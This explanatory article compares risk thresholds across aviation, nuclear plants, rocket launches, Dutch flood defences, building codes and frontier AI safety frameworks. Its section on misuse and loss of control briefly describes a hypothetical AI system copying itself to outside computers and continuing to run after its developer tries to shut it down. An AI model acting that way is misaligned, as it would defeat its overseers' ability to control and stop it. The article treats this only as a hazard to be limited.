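# Setting risk thresholds and safety standards across different catastrophic hazards

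## What a risk threshold is

A risk threshold is a limit on how much risk a regulator, company or society will accept from an activity. It specifies both a severity of harm and how often that harm may occur, such as ten deaths no more than once in 500 years. Regulators and engineers set such limits for aircraft, nuclear plants, buildings and flood defences. Since 2024, many developers of the most capable AI systems have promised to set their own.

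Limits differ greatly between fields. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises aircraft manufacturers to show that any failure preventing continued safe flight and landing has an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight-hour. Engineers who design ordinary US buildings to ASCE 7, the American Society of Civil Engineers' loading standard, accept about a 1% chance that an earthquake will make the building collapse within 50 years. The second probability is ten million times the first, but it covers 50 years rather than one hour of flight.

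The two limits differ in unit as well as in level, so their numbers can't be compared directly. A 1% chance over 50 years is roughly 1 in 5,000 a year for the whole building, while the aviation figure applies to one hour of flight and one kind of failure. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives that figure from a target of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together, divided among an assumed 100 failures that could each cause a fatal accident. An airliner that flew 3,000 hours a year exactly at the overall target would have about a 1 in 3,300 chance of such an accident each year, slightly higher than the building's chance of collapse. A passenger who spends 20 hours a year on board would bear a risk of about 1 in 500,000 a year.

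### Hazard, risk and residual risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as an earthquake, a flood, an attacker or an AI system acting outside human control. Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs over a stated period or amount of use. Severity is the size of the harm, which regulators usually measure in deaths, injuries or money. Risk is the combination of likelihood and severity.

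That last definition is narrower than the one many managers use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the general management standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good outcomes as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, limits risk to the probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) also defines risk in terms of harm, and includes benefits only in the decision about how much harm is acceptable.

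Suppose a town beside a river has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a flood that overtops the embankment and kills ten people. The river is the hazard, 1 in 100 a year is the likelihood and ten deaths is the severity. If the town raises the embankment and cuts the likelihood to 1 in 1,000 a year, the risk that remains with this safeguard in place is the residual risk. If the threshold allows a flood that kills ten people no more than once in 500 years on average, the town meets it only after raising the embankment.

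The simplest threshold is a single pair of numbers. Regulators more often set several pairs, at least for deaths, according to Koessler and colleagues. They may plot these pairs as an F-N curve, a graph of how often events kill N or more people. The FAA's scheme works the same way with four grades of failure, and each step up in severity after the first lowers the permitted probability a hundredfold.

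| Grade of failure | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million or less |
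| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

These figures are less exact than they look. For a catastrophic failure, the FAA may treat a calculated probability as "on the order of" one in a billion if it is within a factor of three of that figure. The FAA also regards a low calculated probability as some evidence of safety, but not necessarily enough. Regardless of the calculated probability, a manufacturer must design the aircraft so that no single failure is catastrophic.

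### Other rules for accepting risk

Besides the ban on single failures, which is a design rule, regulators have several other ways to decide that a risk is acceptable without comparing an estimate with a limit. Koessler and colleagues list three: the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), the operator uses the best available technology, or the people exposed have consented.

ALARP comes from British law. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and everyone else "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, calls this a goal-based duty rather than a prescriptive one such as a fixed dose limit. In practice, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

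A plant can meet a risk threshold and fail an ALARP test, or the reverse. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000 a year. A plant that exposes its neighbours to a risk of 1 in 50,000 meets it, but if a cheap valve would halve that risk, ALARP still requires the operator to fit it. Another plant may have every affordable safeguard and still pose a risk of 1 in 2,000, so it passes the ALARP test but fails the threshold. Supporters of ALARP value the steady pressure to improve. Koessler and colleagues also cite critics, who find it vague and blame it for excessive caution and for holding back innovation.

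A best-available-technology rule is easier to enforce because an inspector checks the equipment and doesn't need to estimate the harm. But the rule doesn't limit the risk that remains once the best equipment is in place. Requiring consent lets the people exposed decide whether to accept the risk. That works tolerably well for a test pilot but badly for a city downwind of a plant, where nobody can ask everyone and a few people will always refuse.

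Each of these rules reflects an ethical choice, which Koessler and colleagues observe that the people choosing rarely make explicit. Thresholds rely most on the principle of utility, since they concern outcomes and general welfare more than individual liberties. Regulators can moderate this emphasis when they design thresholds. US oil and gas facilities, for instance, face stricter thresholds where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons.

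### Acceptable and tolerable risk

British regulators combine a threshold with the requirement to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They distinguish "broadly acceptable" from "tolerable" risks, although the two terms mean nearly the same thing in everyday English. A broadly acceptable risk is so small that the regulator does not press for further reductions. A tolerable risk is one that people put up with for the sake of some benefit, on condition that the operator meets the ALARP requirement.

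The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's general workplace safety regulator, extended this scheme in a 2001 document, *Reducing risks, protecting people*. ONR repeats that document's figures in its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)*. For a member of the public, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable and a risk below 1 in 1 million a year is broadly acceptable. A risk between the two is tolerable, subject to ALARP. Workers have a looser upper limit of 1 in 1,000 a year and the same lower limit. For accidents that would kill 100 people or more through radiation, ONR applies separate upper and lower figures of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year to the site as a whole.

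The unit matters here as much as it did for aircraft. ONR's limits for members of the public apply to one person's yearly risk, but Koessler and colleagues quote the same two numbers per plant-year. A per-plant limit would allow a person living between two plants to bear twice the risk.

The 2026 edition is still a draft. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gives the consultation period as 27 July to 18 September, with the final version due in December. The revision is part of ONR's response to a government taskforce, which asked for "revised tolerability of risk" according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). But the draft keeps the two public figures that Koessler and colleagues took from the 2020 edition.

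The names of these thresholds have changed more than their values. ONR (2026) has replaced "Basic Safety Objectives" with "Regulatory Focus Levels", which better describes the lower boundary of 1 in 1,000,000. Below that level, inspectors should stop asking for improvements, provided the estimate is credible. ONR does not want operators to treat it as a target.

The upper boundary is also less firm than the word "unacceptable" suggests. The framework has no legal status, and the legal duty remains ALARP. If an old plant exceeds the limit, ONR may let it keep running if the operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term. Inspectors should then look for a clear plan to reduce the risk. Otherwise, they consider shutting the plant down. ONR also warns operators against justifying a period of high risk solely because it is short or by averaging the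 risk over a longer time. Averaging could keep a plant within a yearly limit even if the risk was very high for some weeks.

### Where in the chain the limit sits

All the ONR figures so far concern deaths, but a regulator can also set a limit on an earlier step in the events that lead to them. A reactor fault can release radioactive material, which exposes people to a radiation dose that can cause illness or death. Under one of ONR's dose limits, accidents at a facility that could expose someone off the site to more than 1,000 millisieverts, a dose high enough to cause radiation sickness, should together occur no more than once in 10,000 years.

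The FAA sets its limit on the failure, one step earlier in the causal chain, regardless of how many passengers a particular crash would kill. Structural engineers often work from a design event, a specified load that the building must withstand, such as an earthquake of a given rarity. They can then check the strength of the frame without estimating how many people will be inside.

Sometimes a regulator cannot calculate the likelihood at all. The FAA sets no failure probability for escape slides and emergency lighting, because evacuations arise in too many different ways for anyone to calculate one. Instead, it asks for particular design features or reliability demonstrations, which are measurable stand-ins for the harm it wants to prevent.

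AI governance relies much more on stand-ins for risk. Under the EU AI Act, regulators treat training that uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations as a sign that a model may pose "systemic risk". Many developers prefer capability thresholds, levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that these are attractive because abilities are closer to the possible harm than computation is and, for now, easier to measure than risk. The Forum concedes that a developer who looks only at abilities may miss how people will use the system after release.

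In Koessler and colleagues' template for a true AI risk threshold, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider this kind of limit more principled than a capability threshold, but think present estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds from day to day.

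An early link is easier to observe, but it is harder to set a limit for. Deciding how often it would be tolerable for a terrorist to acquire a biological weapon requires a rough estimate of how often an acquisition leads to an attack and how many people the attack would kill. The later links can also change while the limit stays the same. For example, a model's ability to give dangerous advice may remain constant for a year while the number of people willing to act on that advice doubles.

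### Misuse and loss of control

Two kinds of AI hazard recur in the developers' limits: misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system, for example when someone with little training follows a chatbot's instructions to make a nerve agent. Loss of control occurs when a system acts outside the effective control of its developer or user and people cannot readily regain that control. For example, a system might copy itself to outside computers without permission and keep running after its developer has tried to shut it down.

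Developers have had to set limits because 16 companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024 to publish the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union recognised that severe risks could come from help with chemical or biological weapons and from systems that evade human oversight. They also said that they planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds (*Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, 2024).

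The companies' pledge, reproduced by the archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is voluntary and mentions misuse but not loss of control. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge that the residual risk will stay below their thresholds, and not to develop or deploy it if no safeguard can keep the risk below them. They also promise to explain how they set the thresholds and to give examples of intolerable situations. They can choose to define a threshold by a model's abilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model, as long as it is possible to tell whether the model has crossed it.

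Koessler and colleagues warn that a company using capability thresholds may accept far more risk from one capability than from another without noticing. This could happen, for example, if it sets one threshold for weapons advice and another for autonomous action. Limits in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would reveal the difference, but developers have been slow to write them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed the frameworks that developers have published and scored every company below 25% on defining its risk tolerances. Many of their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

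## Deciding what to count and how much risk to accept

Anyone who wants to replace a word like "severe" with a number must decide what to count before deciding how high the number should be.

### Per year or per activity

A limit can apply to a calendar year or to a unit of activity, such as a flight-hour, a rocket launch or a year of operation at one plant. Limits per unit of activity are easier to enforce because each operator can check its own flights or its own plant, but the total risk then grows with the activity. If a regulator allows each reactor one serious accident in 10,000 years, a country with 100 reactors at that limit can expect one every century. A limit on the yearly total would prevent this, but someone would have to divide the total among the operators and cut every share when a new plant opened.

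The FAA, which licenses commercial rocket launches, limits the risk from each launch separately. Under *Safety criteria*, the rule in force in August 2026 in the online US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the chance that a launch kills or seriously injures any particular member of the public must not exceed 1 in a million. Someone living beside a site with 100 launches a year, each at the limit, would face a risk of death or serious injury of about 1 in 10,000 a year, the same figure as Britain's upper limit on the public's risk of death.

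### One person or everyone together

The limit of 1 in a million applies to individual risk, the chance that a particular person is harmed. The eCFR also limits collective risk, the average number of casualties that a launch would cause among the public, to 1 in 10,000. A launch can meet either limit and still exceed the other. Suppose a rocket flies over a city of a million people and exposes each of them to a risk of 1 in a billion. Each person's risk is far below the individual limit, but the expected number of casualties is 1 in 1,000, ten times the collective limit. If the rocket instead flies over a single farmer and exposes him to a risk of 1 in 100,000, the collective risk is well within its limit, but his individual risk is ten times the limit.

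A limit on individual risk also needs a rule about which individual to consider. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) normally uses an invented person with a fixed pattern of exposure, such as a healthy employee who works with a chemical for 40 hours a week. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, this stops employers from claiming that a process is safe because they regularly replace the exposed workers. Averages over a whole population can also hide higher risks to some people. In the late 1990s, gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the British public a year, which is below the level that HSE regards as broadly acceptable. But tenants whose landlords skipped the safety checks faced a higher risk than this average, and HSE still took enforcement action.

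### One hazard or all of them

A rocket can harm the public through debris that hits people, toxic propellant that drifts over a town, or an explosion whose blast wave injures people far away. Until 2016 the FAA gave each of these hazards its own limit of 30 expected casualties per million launches. FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced them with a single limit of 100 per million for all three combined.

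The permitted total barely changed, since the three old limits of 30 in a million add up to 90, but the single limit lets an operator divide that total among the hazards in any way. Under the old rule, a launch with a risk of 60 in a million from debris and 5 in a million from each of the other two hazards failed. A launch with exactly 30 in a million from each hazard passed, although its total was 90 rather than 70. Both launches pass under the single limit, and an operator can reduce whichever risk is cheapest to reduce.

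Dividing the total in advance also lets separate teams check their own hazards without waiting for anyone to add up the results, which is why aircraft designers work with a limit for each failure. A single limit requires a common measure of harm and one body responsible for the sum. The launch rule meets both requirements because it expresses every hazard in casualties and makes the launch operator responsible for the total.

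Dividing a risk limit into shares can also leave a hazard that no share covers. In the same rulemaking, the FAA replaced a single limit for launch and re-entry with separate limits of 100 in a million each. ACTA, a company that analyses launch risks, pointed out that neither limit covers a spacecraft that reaches orbit, breaks down and later falls to Earth out of control. The FAA agreed but said that the law allows it to license only deliberate re-entries.

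ACTA also objected to the rounding. The new limit has one significant figure, so a launch with a calculated risk of 149 in a million rounds down to the limit of 100 in a million and passes. ACTA argued that this put the real limit 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA answered that nobody can calculate launch risks precisely enough for the difference to be meaningful. The Delta II rocket, for example, had failed 9 times in 227 launches before one NASA mission, and accepted methods still gave estimates from under 2% to over 4% for its chance of failing on the next launch. For a new rocket with two successful flights, an FAA formula gives a 28% chance of failure, and there is about a 20% chance that the true chance is at least twice as high.

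The FAA is right about the precision, but uncertainty that large doesn't explain why the operator should benefit from it. Rounding at the limit can turn a fail into a pass, never the reverse. ACTA suggested a limit of 90 in a million, which would have been 95 in practice after rounding. The FAA rejected that limit because it still implied too much precision.

### Accidents that kill many people

An expected number of casualties doesn't show how large the accidents are. A 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty and a 1 in 10 million chance of 1,000 casualties both give 0.0001 expected casualties. The launch rule partly addresses this by also requiring operators to have a way to abort the flight, or enough evidence that the vehicle is reliable, if a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties in areas they do not control.

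Regulators of fixed plants more often use an F-N curve, with the number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency, F, on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. The regulator draws a limit line on the graph, and a plant passes if its curve stays on or below the line at every value of N.

The idea goes back to F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety specialist, who in 1967 proposed a line limiting how often a reactor could release a given quantity of radioactive material. The line limited releases rather than deaths, so the risk to people living nearby still had to be calculated. Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk to any member of the public from a reactor that kept to the line and suggested it would be negligible.

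A straight limit line has the formula F(N) = C/N<sup>a</sup>, where C sets its height and −a is its slope. At a slope of −1, a tenfold increase in deaths cuts the permitted frequency tenfold. Høj explains in *F-N Criterion lines* that frequency multiplied by deaths is then the same everywhere on the line, so one accident that kills 100 people counts the same as 100 accidents that kill one person each. At a slope of −2, a tenfold increase in deaths cuts the permitted frequency a hundredfold, so the line penalises large accidents more heavily than their death toll alone would justify.

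HSE fixes one point on such a graph. For a single major industrial site, it regards an accident that kills 50 people or more as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE does not give a slope in the same passage, and the choice of slope greatly affects the limit for larger accidents. The limit for 500 deaths is 1 in 5,000 multiplied by (50/500)<sup>a</sup>, where −a is the slope. This gives 1 in 50,000 a year at a slope of −1 and 1 in 500,000 at a slope of −2.

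| Accident kills at least | Permitted frequency per year, slope −1 | Permitted frequency per year, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |
| 50 people | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 people | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

The steeper line is stricter for accidents larger than HSE's 50 deaths and laxer for smaller ones. If a plant's curve followed the line exactly, up to a maximum of 1,000 deaths, the plant would kill about 0.07 people a year on average at a slope of −1 and about 0.8 at a slope of −2. A regulator that draws a steep line through a point set for a large accident therefore needs another rule for small accidents, such as a limit on individual risk.

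Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that F-N limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. A line drawn through HSE's point at a slope of −1 illustrates the problem. A plant whose only possible accident would kill 50 people once in 4,000 years, an average of 0.0125 deaths a year, crosses the line and fails. A plant that follows the line all the way to 1,000 deaths passes, although it would kill six times as many people on average and could have far larger accidents. The result depends only on the worst point on each curve, not on how much risk lies elsewhere.

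Evans and Verlander would instead have the decision-maker minimise expected disutility, meaning the average harm from accidents. A regulator that especially dislikes large accidents could give them extra weight in the average. This removes the anomaly, but somebody still has to choose the weights and decide when to stop spending. HSE accepts that F-N curves have drawbacks but finds them helpful "if used sensibly" when little else is available. That seems a fair defence of using a graph to alert inspectors to a problem, but a weaker defence of using a line on it as the only test of whether a plant may operate.

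### Matching existing practice

After deciding what to count, a regulator can choose a risk limit most quickly by copying an existing one. The FAA chose 100 in a million for launches because the US Air Force and NASA had both adopted that figure in 2010. By then, the Air Force had carried out more than 5,000 launches under the older limit of 30 in a million for each hazard. The law allows the FAA to regulate private launches only as far as public safety requires, and the agency saw no reason to hold companies to a stricter limit than the government applied to its own rockets.

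HSE's figure for 50 deaths also comes from a precedent. In the 1970s, officials studied the refineries and chemical stores at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed their reports, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk to the surrounding population was just tolerable. HSE based its criterion on that decision, but warns that the criterion may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

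The main objection is that a precedent shows what people have put up with, perhaps only because nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, according to TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, Dutch engineers before 1953 strengthened dikes mainly from practical experience, without a specified level of safety. In 1953, the sea rose far above any level on record and killed more than 1,800 people.

A long record without casualties can still be weak evidence of low risk. If each of the Air Force's 5,000 launches had carried a risk of 100 in a million, the expected number of casualties would have been 0.5, and a record with none would still have been more likely than not. ACTA and another commenter similarly objected to relying on a small number of successes. The FAA replied that it was relying on the judgement of two expert agencies, not on the record itself, but this leaves open how those agencies chose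 their figure.

A regulator that copies a precedent must also decide which practice to copy. Blue Origin, a launch company, asked the FAA to set the general limit at 1 in 1,000 because government launch ranges had sometimes waived their limits to allow re-entries with that risk. The FAA refused because an ordinary limit should be lower than the risk a regulator might accept in unusual circumstances. Precedent works best as a starting point that the regulator agrees to revisit. The FAA, for example, plans to review its limit as the number of launches, the safety record and the technology change.

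### Inferring the level from behaviour, or asking people

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using accident statistics as an informal precedent. He reasoned that society reaches a rough balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so these statistics can reveal how much risk people accept. Starr compared the deaths per hour of exposure from activities such as flying, driving and skiing with estimates of their benefits. He concluded that people accept risks roughly 1,000 times greater from activities they choose than from those imposed on them.

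Starr's method assumes that people know the risks and could have chosen otherwise. But a worker may take a dangerous job because the town offers no other, and a driver may have no idea how likely a fatal crash is. In such cases, the statistics show which risks people live with, but not whether they find them acceptable.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say how safe each should be. The participants generally thought existing risks were too high, which undermines the assumption that people accept the risks they live with. Their judgements of existing risk bore little relation to the benefits they saw, but they were willing to accept higher risks from activities they considered more beneficial.

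Surveys have the opposite weakness to statistics on people's behaviour, because a participant can demand a much safer car without paying for it. A sample of 76 members of one organisation also doesn't represent the public. A regulator can, however, use both methods. If people's behaviour and their answers indicate the same acceptable level of risk, the regulator has some reason to trust it. If they differ, the regulator should find out whether the people exposed lack information, money or alternatives before treating their behaviour as consent.

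### Comparing with background risk

HSE justifies its lower limit by another approach, comparing a new risk with those people already face. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's risk of dying from any cause is about 1 in 100 a year. An extra risk of 1 in a million a year would increase it by one part in 10,000. HSE notes that people readily accept comparable or higher risks when they use gas and electricity or travel by air.

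The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used a similar comparison in its 1986 safety goals. These limit the risk that a nuclear plant poses to people living nearby to a small fraction of their existing risks from other accidents and from cancer. Most people can understand a relative limit like this without any knowledge of reactors.

A risk doesn't become acceptable just because there are larger ones. Most people would like the background risk to fall, and society spends heavily on medicine and road safety to reduce it. Small risks also add up. A hundred activities that each added a risk of 1 in a million a year would together add 1 in 10,000 a year, which is HSE's upper limit for the public.

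HSE responds that many activities that carry small risks also reduce the background risk. Electricity kills roughly 1 in a million people a year in Britain, but it also heats homes, runs life-support machines and saves many more lives than it takes. This is a good argument for electricity but a weak one for an activity that endangers some people and benefits others, and it doesn't address how many such activities one person should have to bear. Comparing risks with the background is therefore more useful for identifying those too small to deserve an inspector's time than for setting the maximum risk anyone should face.

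### Balancing cost against expected loss

None of the approaches so far accounts for the cost of making an activity safer. After the 1953 flood, the Dutch government appointed the Delta Committee to prevent another disaster, and the mathematician David van Dantzig worked on how high the dikes should be. *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956) starts from the finding that flood height has no practical upper limit. Every dike therefore leaves some chance of a flood, and the question is at what height raising it further would cost more than it saves.

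In the simplest version of the model, the chance that the sea will top the present dikes in a given year is p<sub>0</sub>. Raising them by X metres reduces this chance to p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−αX</sup>, where α describes how quickly higher floods become rarer. Each extra metre costs k. A flood destroys everything of value behind the dike, worth V. If the interest rate is r, the expected losses of all future years are worth p<sub>0</sub>Ve<sup>−αX</sup>/r today. The total to minimise is the building cost plus the expected loss:

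kX + p<sub>0</sub>Ve<sup>−αX</sup>/r

A fixed starting cost also applies, but it is the same for every height and doesn't affect the answer. The total is lowest where the cost of the next centimetre equals the loss it would prevent:

X = (1/α) ln(p<sub>0</sub>Vα/rk)

Van Dantzig applied the formula to the provinces of central Holland, using cautious values. The existing dikes could withstand a sea level of 4.25 metres, and p<sub>0</sub> was 0.0038, or about 1 in 260 a year. He put α at 2.6 per metre, V at 10 billion guilders and k at 42 million guilders per metre. For r he used 2% a year, the interest rate minus the growth in the value of the land. The formula then gives an increase in dike height of 1.83 metres.

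| Increase in height | Yearly chance of a flood | Building cost (million guilders) | Expected loss (million guilders) | Total (million guilders) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 260 | 0 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| 1 metre | 1 in 3,500 | 42 | 141 | 183 |
| 1.83 metres | 1 in 31,000 | 77 | 16 | 93 |
| 2.5 metres | 1 in 175,000 | 105 | 3 | 108 |

The dikes would then withstand a sea level of about 6.1 metres. Van Dantzig also allowed for the dikes slowly sinking and for losses other than property. With the most pessimistic values throughout, his full model gave 6.73 metres, and he considered roughly 6 metres a reasonable estimate of a safe height.

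This method calculates the acceptable probability of a flood. At the best height it equals rk/αV, so a district with twice as much to lose should have half the chance of a flood. *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* traces the country's later legal standards to this work and describes limits that ranged from 1 in 1,250 a year along the upper Rhine and Meuse to 1 in 10,000 in the densely populated west.

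A serious objection to the method is that it gives less protection to people in areas with cheaper property or fewer residents. A regulator can address this by setting a maximum individual risk that applies to everyone and using the cost calculation only to decide where to reduce risk further.

Another objection concerns the value of life. Van Dantzig considered using what the state already paid to prevent deaths at railway crossings and in factories. But the amounts varied so much that he did not want to use the average as a guide. The state spent heavily in a few cases that drew public attention and refused small sums that could have saved many lives elsewhere. Doubling V to account for deaths would have valued each life lost in 1953 at about a million guilders, which he thought far too high for a general rule. It would have raised the dikes by only 27 centimetres more. He concluded that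 the government should choose the multiplier, since no calculation could supply it.

Van Dantzig also doubted whether an average was the right measure for a disaster that might happen once or never. An insurer can rely on averages because it covers thousands of houses, but a country has only one coastline to protect. He kept the average mainly for simplicity and partly compensated by using pessimistic values.

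The economist Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, calls van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong" for a growing economy. Van Dantzig's plan returned the dikes to the same flood probability at each renewal. But if the property behind them has doubled in value since the last renewal, the same probability means twice the expected loss. In *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, Eijgenraam argues for controlling the expected yearly loss instead. Under some conditions, the best policy keeps that loss within a constant range. The permitted probability of a flood then has to fall as the country grows richer, so a threshold that states only a probability can become too lax even if the dike stays the same.

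### Cost and limits together: ALARP in use

In van Dantzig's model, spending stops when the next guilder prevents less than a guilder of loss. Britain's ALARP rule requires spending to continue until the cost of further protection is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If a cost became grossly disproportionate at, say, three times the benefit, the dikes in the worked example would be 42 centimetres higher.

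British courts have not fixed such a multiple. In *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*, which HSE names as the key case, the Court of Appeal had to decide whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The court held that the risk must be weighed against the measures needed to remove it, and that cost counts for less as the risk grows. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, adds that the judgement should take account of the possibility of many deaths at once.

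The evidence an operator needs also depends on the level of risk. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, an operator whose risk was above the upper limit had to reduce it almost regardless of cost. Between the limits, the operator had to make a case specific to its site, with more detail for higher risks. Below the lower limit, it could rely on up-to-date codes and established good practice.

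The upper limits seldom affect decisions. HSE derived them from the activities that are hardest to control, so most industries meet them easily. In 1999/2000 about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, against a limit of 1 in 1,000. Most of the pressure to improve comes from good practice, which HSE expects whatever the estimated risk. If fitting a guard to a machine is good practice, the employer must do so even if the machine runs for only a few minutes.

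Cost can also make the level stricter. HSE advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if the residents' risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of its upper limit for the public. Refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with rebuilding a plant that already has neighbours.

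## How one building standard treats wind, snow, earthquake and tsunami

ASCE 7, *Minimum Design Loads and Associated Criteria for Buildings and Other Structures*, covers earthquakes, snow, wind, floods and tsunamis. Building codes across the United States refer to it, so it sets the minimum strength of most new buildings there. The current edition dates from 2022. An engineer may have to apply several chapters to the same building, and those chapters allow different levels of risk depending on the hazard.

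### Load, resistance and the reliability index

A load is the force that a hazard puts on part of a building, such as the weight of snow on a roof beam. The part fails when the load exceeds its resistance, which is the largest load it can carry. Engineers know neither exactly, because snowfall varies from year to year and steel beams of the same type vary in strength.

Designers don't normally calculate a failure probability for each beam. They use a formula with safety margins built in. For a snow-covered roof, the formula given in STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* amounts to

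φR ≥ 1.2D + 1.0S

Here R is the beam's nominal strength, D is the weight of the roof and S is the specified snow load. The factor φ, which is 0.9 for a steel beam in bending, allows for beams that are weaker than they should be. If the roof weighs 15 pounds per square foot and the specified snow load is 40, the right-hand side is 18 + 40 = 58. The beam then needs a nominal strength of at least 58 / 0.9, or about 64.

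The committee that writes the standard sets these loads and factors to achieve a chosen reliability index, β, which expresses a failure probability on the scale of the normal distribution. In the simplest case, load and resistance both follow normal distributions, and

β = (μ<sub>R</sub> − μ<sub>L</sub>) / √(σ<sub>R</sub>² + σ<sub>L</sub>²)

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and the subscripts R and L stand for resistance and load. Suppose a beam has a mean strength of 110 with a standard deviation of 12, and the heaviest load in 50 years has a mean of 50 with a standard deviation of 16. The average margin is 60, the combined standard deviation is 20, and β is 3.0. If the standard deviation of the load doubles to 32, β falls to about 1.8 and the chance of failure rises from 0.1% to 4%, although the average load hasn't changed.

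A β of 3.0 means failure lies three standard deviations below the average margin. If the margin is normally distributed, the probability of failure is 0.00135, or about 1 in 740. Because the load in the example is the heaviest in 50 years, this probability covers 50 years, and dividing it by 50 gives the average yearly probability.

| β over 50 years | Chance of failure in 50 years | Average chance per year |
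|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 3.0 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 37,000 |
| 3.5 | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 215,000 |
| 4.0 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |

### Targets for ordinary loads

ASCE 7 sorts buildings into four risk categories by the danger to life if they fail. Risk Category I is for structures that pose little danger to anyone, such as barns. Category II includes most homes, shops and offices. Category III includes buildings whose failure would endanger many people, and Category IV includes essential facilities such as emergency hospitals.

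For snow, wind and other ordinary loads, the standard's target for Category II is a β of 3.0, which it rounds to a yearly failure probability of 3 in 100,000. *Tornado Effects on Buildings*, by Amoroso, Jampole and Morgan, gives the yearly figure for Category III as 1.25 in 100,000. Both figures apply to failures that do not spread through the building. The Category II figure also assumes that the failing part is ductile, meaning that it bends before it breaks.

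These targets came from existing practice, because the committee originally calibrated its load formulas to the reliability of buildings in use several decades ago. Amoroso and colleagues infer that a building designed to the current standard should have roughly the same risk of structural failure as one built 30 or 40 years ago.

Nobody can check a probability of 3 in 100,000 a year by watching one building. STRUCTURE magazine suggests imagining about 10,000 American communities, of which no more than one should see failures from snow every three years or so. Weather records all cover less than 150 years, and many cover less than 50, so engineers have to extrapolate far beyond the heaviest snow anyone has measured.

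### Targets for earthquakes

For earthquakes, ASCE 7 limits the chance that a building collapses, both over 50 years and in a single very strong earthquake, called the risk-targeted maximum considered earthquake (MCE<sub>R</sub>). *Tsunami Design Target Reliabilities* (Chock, 2017) gives the figures below for both.

| Risk category | Chance of collapse in 50 years | Average chance per year | Chance of collapse in the maximum considered earthquake |
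|---|---|---|---|
| II | 1% | 2 in 10,000 | 10% |
| III | 0.5% | 1 in 10,000 | 5–6% |
| IV | 0.3% | 0.6 in 10,000 | 2.5–3% |

The 10% chance of collapse applies to the maximum considered earthquake. The standard also defines a "design earthquake", which engineers use to calculate the forces on a building. *Seismic Design Criteria*, the standard's chapter 11, sets its effects at two-thirds of those of the maximum considered earthquake, so a building's chance of collapse in the design earthquake is well below 10%.

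### Why the two yearly figures are hard to compare

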